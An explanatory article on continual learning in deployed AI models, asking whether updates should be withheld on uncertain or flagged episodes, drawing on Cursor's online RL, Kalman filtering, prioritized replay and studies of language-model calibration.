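# Should AI systems stop learning from episodes they are uncertain about?

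## How deployed models keep learning, and what holding back an update means

Continual learning means updating an AI model after its release, using data from its use. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn this way from one conversation to the next. Their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, stay fixed between releases. Some other deployed models are updated every few hours. A developer who lets a model learn from its own use has to decide which experiences it should learn from, because some would teach it the wrong lessons.

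One proposed safeguard is to suspend training on any episode in which the model was uncertain, or which a monitor, classifier, reviewer or user marked as suspect. An episode is one interaction, from request to outcome, and any feedback that followed. The effect of this rule depends on the source of the training signal in each episode and on what remains in the training data after these episodes are removed.

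### The learning loop

A code-completion tool shows the process at its simplest. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, has a model called Tab that guesses a programmer's next edit and displays the guess as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains Tab on what happens next. The loop has six steps:

1. The model acts. Tab shows a suggestion.
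2. Feedback arrives, or does not. A programmer accepts the suggestion or rejects it. A chatbot user may simply close the window.
3. The system forms a target: the answer, score or reward towards which an update will push the model. Tab's target is a reward, positive for an accepted suggestion and negative for a rejected one.
4. An update filter selects the episodes that may cause an update. The share that passes is the filter's coverage.
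5. The update changes the model's weights, or a stored memory that the model acts on.
6. The new version goes to users, and its behaviour produces the next batch of episodes.

Because of that last step, a bad lesson can come back as fresh data.

The source of the target in step three matters. Some targets come from external feedback, such as a correction, a user's reaction or a test result. Others come from the model itself. For example, the system might ask the model the same question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn a user's reaction into a target. They run the model over its own reply twice, once with the user's next message included and once without, and compare the probability of each word. If a user had asked for a bare yes or no and complained about the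 extra words, those words become less probable when the complaint is included, and the update makes them rarer in future replies. The model therefore sets the target through its own interpretation of the user's complaint.

### Which systems learn after release

Online learning updates a model within minutes or hours of an interaction. Industrial recommender systems routinely train this way, in small steps on a stream of clicks, views and purchases (*Inherit4Rec*, 2026). At Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, the model that picks live-stream advertisements trains continually on new reactions and periodically sends its new weights to the servers (Ye, Liu and colleagues, *TAGR*, 2026). That advertising system serves more than 400 million people a day.

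The practice is rarer among language models. Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of it and collect the data for the next training step. Jackson and colleagues called their approach unusual because most other providers released new models only every few months. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor has since extended the method to its coding agent, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

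Cursor has a mathematical reason to hurry. Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes actions that earned a high reward more probable and actions that earned a low reward less probable. The method gives an unbiased estimate of how to change the weights only if the actions came from the version now in training. After a single update, every earlier episode comes from a previous version, so Cursor needs new episodes.

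General-purpose chatbots learn from use in larger, slower steps. Their developers collect logs, fine-tune the existing model (train it further), then test and release the new version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, in about a year, and that the April 2025 update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of its rewards. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), users of its consumer plans can choose whether their chats and coding sessions can be used to train future Claude models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy.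 In January 2026 it judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. By March, when Cursor published its account of Composer, at least one coding agent was learning from its users several times a day.

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to new inputs as they arrive, using only signals it can compute from them. Tent, a standard method, changes a small set of weights so that the model's predictions put more probability on fewer answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works only if confident predictions are usually right. When they are wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistakes, and training on these bad targets can cause collapse, a lasting fall in performance. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to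 take a few training steps on each prompt and then restore the original weights, so that no error carries over to later prompts.

For language models, learning after deployment is still mostly research. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewrites one part of each processing block while the model runs. Other research systems train on a single hard problem in mathematics or science until they solve it. *Agentic-TTT* (October 2026) still treats the choice between adapting to a given input and answering with frozen weights as an unsolved problem for language models, and it traces earlier filters of this kind mainly to computer vision. Much of the evidence about filtering by confidence therefore comes from image models and may not carry over to a chatbot or a coding agent.

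An agent with frozen weights can also learn by writing to a memory that it reads in later episodes. ChatGPT's user memory works this way, and *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a shared store of rules drawn from feedback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from continual learning because an operator can delete a bad document but cannot reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. This difference matters a great deal for repair but less for choosing what to learn, since a wrong rule in memory can still mislead the agent each time it retrieves the rule.

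### The safeguard and its variants

The safeguard acts at step four of the loop. Either the model's own low confidence or a flag set on the episode by a monitor, classifier, reviewer or user can trigger it. One can occur without the other, since a model may be sure of an answer that a user flags, or unsure of one that nobody flags.

The developer then decides separately what to do with the episode. Training commonly minimises a weighted average of losses, Σwℓ / Σw, where ℓ measures how far the model's output in an episode is from the target and w is the episode's weight. Five variants of the safeguard differ in how they treat w and the target.

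- Drop the episode, which sets w to zero for good. EATA, one of the test-time methods that Niu and colleagues survey, filters out samples with unreliable predictions in this way.
- Give it less weight. At Kuaishou an episode that ends in a purchase or a click on the shopping cart counts for more than a brief visit to a live stream, because the visit is weaker evidence of what the user wanted. When Ye and colleagues added this weighting alone, the share of cases in which the right advertisement was among the model's top 128 rose from 72.8% to 73.5%. Their formula also multiplies in the commercial value of the customer and the advertisement, so a low weight there does not always signal doubt.
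- Hold it for review, which keeps w at zero until more is known. The agent that Tablan and colleagues tested may try to write to its memory in mid-conversation, but the system commits nothing until the episode has ended and the feedback is in.
- Ask for a correction. The episode stays, and a target from a user, an expert or a test replaces the doubtful one.
- Count it as a failure. The episode stays with a negative reward, as Cursor now does when Composer issues a broken command to one of its tools.

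Each way of handling uncertain episodes has a drawback. Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, removing one episode increases the share of all the others, so a developer who drops the doubtful cases also gives the confident ones more influence. Holding episodes for review works poorly with online learning, because an episode that waits a week for a reviewer comes from a version of the model that is many updates old. Corrections take someone's time. A rule that counts every uncertain episode as a failure will penalize some correct answers.

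### Declining to answer and declining to learn

None of these choices determines what the user sees, because whether a system gives an answer can be set separately from whether it learns from the case.

GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor's code-completion tool Tab, at one time scored each possible suggestion and showed nothing if the score fell below 15%, according to a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. That rule controls what users see but doesn't determine what the model learns. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing. To train a model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it, the company can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.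 Below 25% this is negative, so showing nothing gives a higher average reward. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated but follows the same principle. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher.

Tab learns this restraint from rejected suggestions, many of which presumably had a low chance of acceptance from the start. An update filter that dropped low-confidence episodes would discard the penalties that teach the model to hold back. So a developer who wants a model to abstain when it is unsure has a reason to keep training on cases where it was unsure and made a suggestion anyway. But when the model withholds a suggestion, it gets no feedback on whether that suggestion would have been right.

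A user's complaint can improve the next reply in the same conversation without changing the model for anyone else. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that a user's message may give no reliable basis for a lasting change, or may justify one only for a certain kind of task. For example, a request for a shorter summary doesn't show that all summaries should be shorter.

### What an update can damage

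Even a correct lesson can harm a model by causing catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a neural network learns something new. This happens because old and new skills share the same weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets up a test that trains a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and checks after each whether the model can still use the earlier ones. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish two ways forgetting happens. In a collision, one or a few updates conflict strongly with existing behaviour. In erosion, many weak conflicts add up, and no single episode stands out for a filter to catch. They measure the strength of an update by its "energy", which for one word of training text is 1 − 2q + Σπ², where q is the probability the model gave to the target word and Σπ² is the sum of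 the squared probabilities of all words. If a model gives the target word a probability of 1% and spreads the rest evenly over 99 other words, the energy is 0.99. If it instead puts the remaining 99% on one wrong word, the energy is 1.96. Contradicting a confident model therefore produces the stronger update, and a filter that removes only uncertain episodes lets that update through.

The damage can extend to safety, since the same weights also store what the model learned about refusing harmful requests, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. A model also loses its certification when its weights change, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one fixed set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers this loss a tighter constraint on continual learning than computing time.

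The case for holding back an uncertain update is that any update can damage old skills and invalidates earlier tests, and one with a target that is probably wrong brings little benefit. If the model generated the target itself, training on it may only reinforce the error that produced it. Feedback from users can also be malicious. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* observes that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every reaction. Skipping the episode takes no human labour and leaves the model as its developers tested it.

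The case against skipping uncertain episodes is that a model often has the most to learn from them. Niu and colleagues warn that confidence filters may discard useful hard samples when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Poor calibration also lets confident mistakes through the filter. A model that never trains on its hard cases may keep failing at them, and the filter may keep excluding them. When a trustworthy correction is available, the model's doubt about its own answer is no reason to ignore it.

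## When uncertainty calls for more learning and when for less

A model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is partly random (aleatoric uncertainty). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, whose flips a language model could not predict correctly more than half the time, however much training data or context it had. But one correct example may be enough for a model to learn the capital of a small country.

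Uncertainty is a reason to learn more from an episode when it comes from the model's ignorance, but a reason to learn less when it comes from noise in the target. A noisy target may be wrong, or may vary in ways a model can't learn to predict.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960 and engineers use to navigate spacecraft, puts ignorance and noise into one fraction. Suppose a learner has an estimate m of some quantity, and P is the variance of its error. An observation z arrives with error variance R. The learner moves part of the way from the old estimate to the observation:

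new estimate = m + K(z − m)

At K = 0 the learner ignores the observation, and at K = 1 it adopts the observation outright. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the best value in between. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P + K²R. Its derivative with respect to K is −2(1 − K)P + 2KR, and setting that to zero gives the Kalman gain:

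K = P / (P + R)

Suppose a learner's estimate is 10 and it then observes 20, a surprise of ten units. If the learner knows little and the observation is good, with P = 4 and R = 1, the gain is 4/5 = 0.8 and the estimate moves to 18. If the learner is well informed and the observation is poor, with P = 1 and R = 4, the gain is 1/5 = 0.2 and the same surprise moves the estimate only to 12.

The gain reaches zero only when the learner is already certain or the observation carries no information. Pei and colleagues stress that even the worse of two instruments carries some information, so the best estimate gives its reading a small weight. In the case with P = 1 and R = 4, ignoring the observation leaves the variance at 1, while giving it a weight of 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8. Averaging the estimate and the observation equally raises it to 1.25. It is therefore better to drop a noisy observation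 than to weight it equally, and better still to give it a smaller weight. But choosing the right weight requires knowing R, and a developer who has no idea how noisy the targets are may still do better to drop them.

Training a neural network is more complicated than estimating one number, but the closest counterpart to the gain is an episode's weight w in the loss multiplied by the size of the training step.

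The formula also depends on two assumptions that can fail when a system trains on deployment data. One is that the observation has no systematic error. Averaging many readings reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, or feedback from users who always prefer flattery.

The other assumption is that the observation's error is unrelated to the learner's own. A model that trains on its own answers violates this completely, because the "observation" contains the same mistake as the estimate. If the learner applied the formula anyway, with P = 4 and R = 1, its stated variance would fall from 4 to 0.8 without any new information, and this false confidence is one cause of collapse.

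### The same filter with two kinds of target

The effect of dropping episodes the model is uncertain about depends on where their training targets come from. Suppose a system has 1,000 episodes a day. The model is confident about 800 and gets 95% of them right. It is uncertain about the other 200 and gets 60% right.

| Episodes | Number | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 760 | 40 |
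| Unsure | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |

Suppose first that the model trains on its own answers. Without a filter, 120 of the 1,000 targets (12%) are wrong. If the developer drops the 200 uncertain episodes, 40 of the remaining 800 (5%) are wrong. The filter also removes 120 correct answers, but the model could already produce those, so the loss is modest.

Now suppose that reviewers check every episode and correct every error. They make 120 corrections that day, 80 of them in the unsure group, so the same filter discards two thirds of the corrections. An unsure episode is eight times as likely as a confident one to contain a correction (40% against 5%), so the filter removes the most instructive fifth of the data.

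The same low confidence can call for less learning or more, depending on who supplies the target. When the model supplies it, low confidence means the target is unreliable, so R, the measurement noise in the Kalman gain, is high and the gain should be small. If the target comes from a reviewer, low confidence means the model has something to learn. The gain should then be large because P, the uncertainty in the model's current estimate, is high.

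Real reviewers make mistakes. If they get one case in ten wrong, regardless of whether the model was right, they fix 72 wrong answers and spoil 12 correct ones in the unsure group. In the confident group, they fix 36 and spoil 76. A developer with reviewers like these should learn from them where the model is unsure and be wary of them where it is confident, which is the reverse of the proposed safeguard. The advantage shrinks if reviewers also struggle with the cases the model finds hard. They would have to be wrong in 40% of the unsure cases, as often as the model itself, before they spoiled as many answers as they fixed.

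### Designs that learn more from surprise

Several training methods deliberately concentrate on what a model predicted badly. An influential one comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An agent learning a video game stores its past moves and their results in a buffer, then trains on samples from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed sampling the surprising moves more often. Its measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error:

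δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent received, V(s) is the value it predicted for the old situation, V(s′) is its prediction for the new one, and γ discounts future rewards. The chance of replaying a move is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^α. The small constant ε gives every move some chance of being replayed, and setting α to zero makes all moves equally likely. New moves enter the buffer at top priority, so the agent trains on each of them at least once. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts prioritized replay to language models.

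Surprise is a poor guide when outcomes are random, because they stay surprising however often the agent sees them. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck in front of a screen of static.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, reproduced the problem with five slot machines that all paid the same on average but differed in how much the payout varied. Replay by prediction error kept returning to the most erratic machine and neglected the steadiest one, even after the estimates had come close to the true average. They replaced the error with a priority that compares epistemic uncertainty E with aleatoric uncertainty A:

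priority = ½ log(1 + E/A)

This priority is the information that a learner gains from one observation. If E is P and A is R, it equals −½ log(1 − K), where K is the Kalman gain. With natural logarithms, the priority is about 0.80 when P = 4 and R = 1, and about 0.11 when P = 1 and R = 4.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimated both quantities by training ten predictors on different parts of the data. They measured E by combining the predictors' disagreement with their average distance from the target, and A by the spread of outcomes in the averaged forecast. Across 57 Atari games, their method had a higher median score than replay by prediction error, including when both used the same ten predictors and differed only in the priority. The results average only three runs per game. In a simpler task, a maze with random rewards near the start, replay by prediction error wasted many samples on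 the noise but still beat uniform sampling, so favoring surprising samples can help even when some of the surprise is noise.

Labelled data has a similar problem. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) found that when they selected the examples with the highest loss, they mostly got examples whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. They instead trained a second, smaller model on held-out data, subtracted its loss on each candidate example from the current model's loss, and trained the current model on the examples with the largest difference. The difference is small for a mislabelled photograph, because both models have a high loss on it, and for an example the current model has already learned, because its loss is already low. A large difference indicates an example that the current model has not yet learned but that a model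 can learn to predict from other data.

On Clothing-1M, a set of more than a million web photographs with unreliable labels, this method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached 2% higher final accuracy. An earlier workshop version, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), tested a method that avoided only the noisy examples. It did no better than random selection because the training data still contained many examples too easy to teach the model anything. A filter that removes uncertain episodes and keeps all the confident ones has the same weakness.

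Titans, an architecture from Google Research, uses surprise to decide what a model should remember while it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a memory module, a small neural network whose weights change as text comes in. They measure surprise by the gradient of the module's loss, ∇ℓ, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that the new text calls for. The update has two parts:

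S(t) = ηS(t−1) − θ∇ℓ

M(t) = M(t−1) + S(t)

M stands for the memory's weights, and θ sets how much the current surprise counts. The term ηS(t−1) carries over surprise from the preceding text, because the sentences after a surprising passage may matter even if they aren't surprising themselves. When the subject changes, η can fall towards zero. The full design also lets old contents decay, since the memory has limited room.

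*Titans + MIRAS*, a plain-language account by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report, which produces a large gradient and therefore a strong memory. Because a typo can produce a large gradient too, they also built a variant called YAAD, which uses the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so YAAD still learns from a surprising input, but past a certain point more surprise doesn't make the update stronger.

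*Titans* shows that surprise can drive learning in a deployed model, but it is weak evidence about permanent updates. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design of the same type, points out that what the memory learns typically does not carry over to a new context once the system clears the memory, so bad lessons disappear too. *Titans Revisited* (2025) also found the original results hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices open.

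### A band between too unsure and too sure

A filter can also discard both the most and the least confident examples. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, derived such a rule for a model that handles images and text. Before answering a user's question about a picture, the model makes up similar questions and answers, then generates images to match. It learns from these examples either by training on them or by reading them in its prompt. Some of the images don't match their answers, so some of the targets are wrong.

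Let p be the probability that the model gives to the intended answer when it looks at the practice image, and q(p) the chance that this answer is actually right for the image. A right example brings a benefit α, a wrong one does harm β, and both effects scale with v(p), the amount left to learn. Every example also has a cost λ, because it uses computing time and may crowd out a better one. The expected value of keeping an example is

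U(p) = v(p)[αq(p) − β(1 − q(p))] − λ

and the rule is to keep it when U(p) is positive. To get actual limits, Kaya and colleagues assume that confidence is calibrated, so q(p) = p, and that the amount left to learn is v(p) = 1 − p. The value becomes

U(p) = (1 − p)[αp − β(1 − p)] − λ

This curve rises and then falls. If λ is below α²/(4(α + β)), it is positive between two limits:

p = [α + 2β ± √(α² − 4λ(α + β))] / (2(α + β))

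If a correct lesson adds 1, a wrong lesson subtracts 1, and learning from any example subtracts a further 0.05, the model should learn from examples where its confidence is between about 56% and 94%. If a wrong lesson does three times as much harm, the range narrows to 82–93%.

The upper limit exists because easy examples waste resources, and the lower one because doubtful targets may be wrong. If training on an example used no resources, the upper limit would move to 100%, but the lower one would stay at β/(α + β). If every target were right, q(p) would be 1 and the value would be α(1 − p) − λ, which is highest where the model is least sure. With the same numbers as before, the model should then learn from everything below 95%. Trustworthy corrections remove the lower limit, for the same reason that they reversed the conclusion about the filter in the example of 1,000 episodes.

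*SIMIT* treats low confidence in two ways. It makes more practice examples when the model is unsure about the user's question, because the model seems to need the practice. But if the model is unsure about the answer to a practice example, *SIMIT* discards the example, because that answer may be a bad training target.

The evidence for the band is weaker than the derivation suggests. Kaya and colleagues searched for the best limits using 50 labelled examples from each of 17 benchmarks, rather than calculating them from α, β and λ, which nobody has measured. The full method, with training on a whole test set, raised scores by an average of 6.39%. Making the same number of practice examples for every question reduced the gain to 3.27%, and also removing the confidence band raised it to 4.35%, so the band made results worse when the number of examples was fixed. They attribute this to having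 tuned the band and the number of examples together, which is plausible, but they never removed only the band from the full method.

When a developer applies the rule to real episodes, it could discard the corrections that the model most needs. In *SIMIT*, p is the model's confidence in the target, which in a reviewed episode would be the correction. A model that was confidently wrong gives the correction a very low probability, so a band with a fixed lower limit would exclude it.

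### When one score has several causes

The rules above assume that a developer can separate ignorance from noise, but a single confidence score mixes them. A model may give 50% to each of two answers because the outcome is random, like a coin toss, or because it never learned the relevant fact. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains why the score cannot distinguish these cases. A single predictor represents one hypothesis about the world, and its probabilities describe how random the outcome is under that hypothesis, not how likely the hypothesis is to be wrong. Representing the chance of a wrong hypothesis requires several hypotheses, as with the ten predictors in the Atari experiments.

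Even then, the two kinds of uncertainty may not separate cleanly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that raises this doubt about large models, where incomplete knowledge and random variation interact. The boundary also depends on what information the model receives. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that more training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features (facts about each case) can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Whether a programmer will accept a suggested edit may look random to a model that has only the current line, but much of the apparent noise may become predictable if the model also has the programmer's last ten edits. Training repeatedly on the episode would not supply that missing information, and dropping the episode would hide the need for it.

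*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) suggests a more practical definition of uncertainty, based on how an actual learner's predictions change as it gets more data instead of on an ideal learner that nobody can build. An update filter would then check whether training on other episodes of the same type reduces the error on a given episode. The second model of Mindermann and colleagues is one way to check this, but it needs held-out data with reasonably good labels, which a stream of unreviewed chats does not provide.

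A third possible cause of surprise is that the world has changed. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use a version of the Kalman gain that allows for this. If v is the variance of the changes between one observation and the next, the gain becomes

K = (P + v) / (P + v + R)

Suppose the learner's estimate has variance P = 1 and the observation noise has variance R = 4. In a stable world, the gain is 0.2, so the estimate moves 20% of the way toward the new observation. If the true value also drifts between observations with variance v = 3, the gain rises to 0.5, because the old estimate may be out of date. The learner should therefore update faster when the world is changing and slower when observations are noisy, but in both cases it sees only that outcomes have become less predictable.

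Learners can confuse noise with change. In simulations reported in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, a learner that could not represent noise mistook it for change and learned faster as the noise increased. People made a similar mistake in the experiments reported in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, giving more weight to each new outcome when outcomes became noisier.

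Piray and Daw point out that change makes consecutive outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike. If a software library renames a function, a coding model's suggestions will fail in the same way all afternoon, whereas careless clicks will be scattered. A filter that judges each episode alone cannot use this pattern. Holding the unsure episodes for a few hours and comparing them would let a developer tell a renamed function from a run of bad clicks, but the delay makes holding episodes awkward for systems such as Cursor's.

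## How a system tells that it is uncertain, and how often it is wrong

A filter that drops or holds uncertain episodes needs a confidence score for each episode and a threshold below which it acts. In selective prediction, a model likewise answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is any good, also lowers risk, which here means the share of wrong targets among the episodes that pass. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

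In the earlier example, the model trains on its own answers from a day of 1,000 episodes and gets 880 of them right. The table splits these episodes into confidence bands, and its last three columns show the result of keeping each band and all the bands above it.

| Confidence | Episodes | Right answers | Coverage | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 500 | 490 | 50% | 2% | 540 |
| 80–95% | 300 | 270 | 80% | 5% | 360 |
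| 60–80% | 120 | 84 | 92% | 8.3% | 384 |
| Below 60% | 80 | 36 | 100% | 12% | 480 |

In the cost column, training on one wrong target counts as four times as harmful as losing one episode. Keeping the top two bands lets in 40 wrong targets and drops 200 episodes, for a total of 4 × 40 + 200 = 360, which is lower than for any other choice.

Chow's rule, which the engineer C. K. Chow set out in 1970, gives the same answer without trying every threshold. It rejects a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejection. If p is the chance that the target is right, the filter should drop the episode when

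(1 − p) × cost of a wrong target > cost of dropping

which is the same as

p < 1 − (cost of dropping / cost of a wrong target)

If a wrong target does four times as much harm as a lost episode, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 75%, which falls inside the third band. Only 70% of the answers in that band are right, so the filter drops it. If a wrong target did only twice as much harm, the threshold would fall to 50% and the third band would be worth keeping.

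Here p equals the model's confidence only if the model supplied the target. If a reviewer who is right 95% of the time corrected the answer, p is 95%, so the rule keeps the episode no matter how unsure the model was.

### Scale and order

An estimate of p can go wrong in two ways. The first is that its scale can be wrong, for example if answers with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

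A score can also rank wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can be fairly good at ranking problems by how likely it is to solve them, yet very bad at estimating the chances themselves. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%. Its estimates still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. It solved 24% of the 17 problems it had rated at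 75% or higher, and 7% of the others.

A developer can avoid the question of scale by dropping a fixed share of episodes, such as the lowest-scoring 20%. Only the order matters then. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give an exact formula for the error rate among the answers that remain:

remaining error rate = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here π is the error rate before filtering, b is the share of answers removed, and R is the share of all errors removed. In the example, the 200 removed episodes include 80 of the 120 errors, so the error rate among the remaining episodes is 0.12 × (1/3) / 0.8 = 5%.

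Gulati and Wunder also prove that AUROC depends on the average of R over every b from 0 to 100%. A developer who can review only 5% of answers cares about R at b = 5%. In one of their tests, two scores had AUROCs too close to tell apart, but when 5% of answers were reviewed, using one score caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than using the other.

### What a language model's confidence can come from

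Two studies compare several signals. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 24 methods that need only a model's output. For the first study, the table gives the range across question sets. For the second, it gives averages over three question sets and four models, with a range where the study tried four ways of asking for confidence.

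| Signal | Extra cost per answer | AUROC | Calibration error (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | 0.67–0.84 | 10–20 | Hobelsberger and colleagues |
| Stated confidence, asked once | A few words | 0.55–0.70 | 12–34 | Hobelsberger and colleagues |
| Stated confidence, asked once | A few words | 0.70–0.77 | 14–25 | Wang and Zhang |
| Stated confidence over five answers | Four more answers | 0.79–0.83 | 9–15 | Wang and Zhang |
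| Agreement among five sampled answers (semantic entropy) | Five more answers and a comparison | 0.76 | 16 | Wang and Zhang |

A language model's uncertainty can be estimated from its **token probabilities**. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. Longer answers also get lower probabilities. Ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%, while fifty give about 8%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that this method also mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because many sentences can express the same answer.

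In data from Hobelsberger and colleagues, token probability had a higher AUROC than agreement on trivia questions, 0.84 against 0.79. But the two methods scored different answers, of which 61% were right for token probability and 51% for agreement, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

**Entropy.** The entropy of a prediction, −Σp log p, is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads the probability over many. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested entropy measures on models that read images as well as text. Averaging entropy over an answer's tokens takes little compute, but its AUROC was about 0.57, little better than guessing. Semantic entropy, which compares whole answers by meaning, reached about 0.7 but took six to eleven times as much compute as a single answer.

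**Agreement between answers.** To compute semantic entropy, a system asks the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The system then calculates the entropy from the group sizes. Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of zero, and ten that split into groups of seven, two and one give about 0.80. An update filter runs after the user has received a reply, so the extra answers take computing time but don't delay the reply.

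Agreement among repeated answers fails as a measure of certainty when the model repeats the same mistake, as Hobelsberger and colleagues warn, because ten identical wrong answers look like certainty. Calibration error can also make agreement look less useful than it is. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions for small Qwen models. Agreement had twice the calibration error, 6.8 points against 3.3, but was also twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence, after rescaling, stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. A score that is nearly the same for every answer can have a small calibration error and still be useless for filtering, because the filter will pass almost everything or almost nothing.

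*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had the better risk-coverage curve. With so few questions, either result could be due to chance.

**Stated confidence.** Asking a model how sure it is requires no special access, but the answer is usually overconfident. On grade-school maths problems, Llama 3.2's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only 65% of its answers were right. Wang and Zhang got better results by asking for several candidate answers, plus "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 100%. The model and task matter more than the prompt. When Wang and Zhang asked only for reasoning, an answer and a confidence, the calibration error ranged from 1 point for GPT-5-mini on questions about a passage of text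 to 64 points for a small Qwen3 model on questions that combine several facts.

Stronger models are not reliably better at judging their own uncertainty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got only 83% right. A filter that removed answers below 90% confidence would have kept every mistake. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, averaging 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true overconfidence is probably somewhat smaller.

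In *Blind Spots* (2026), every agent overestimated its chance of completing command-line tasks by 13 to 41 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident on multiple-choice questions and that newer models were not always better calibrated.

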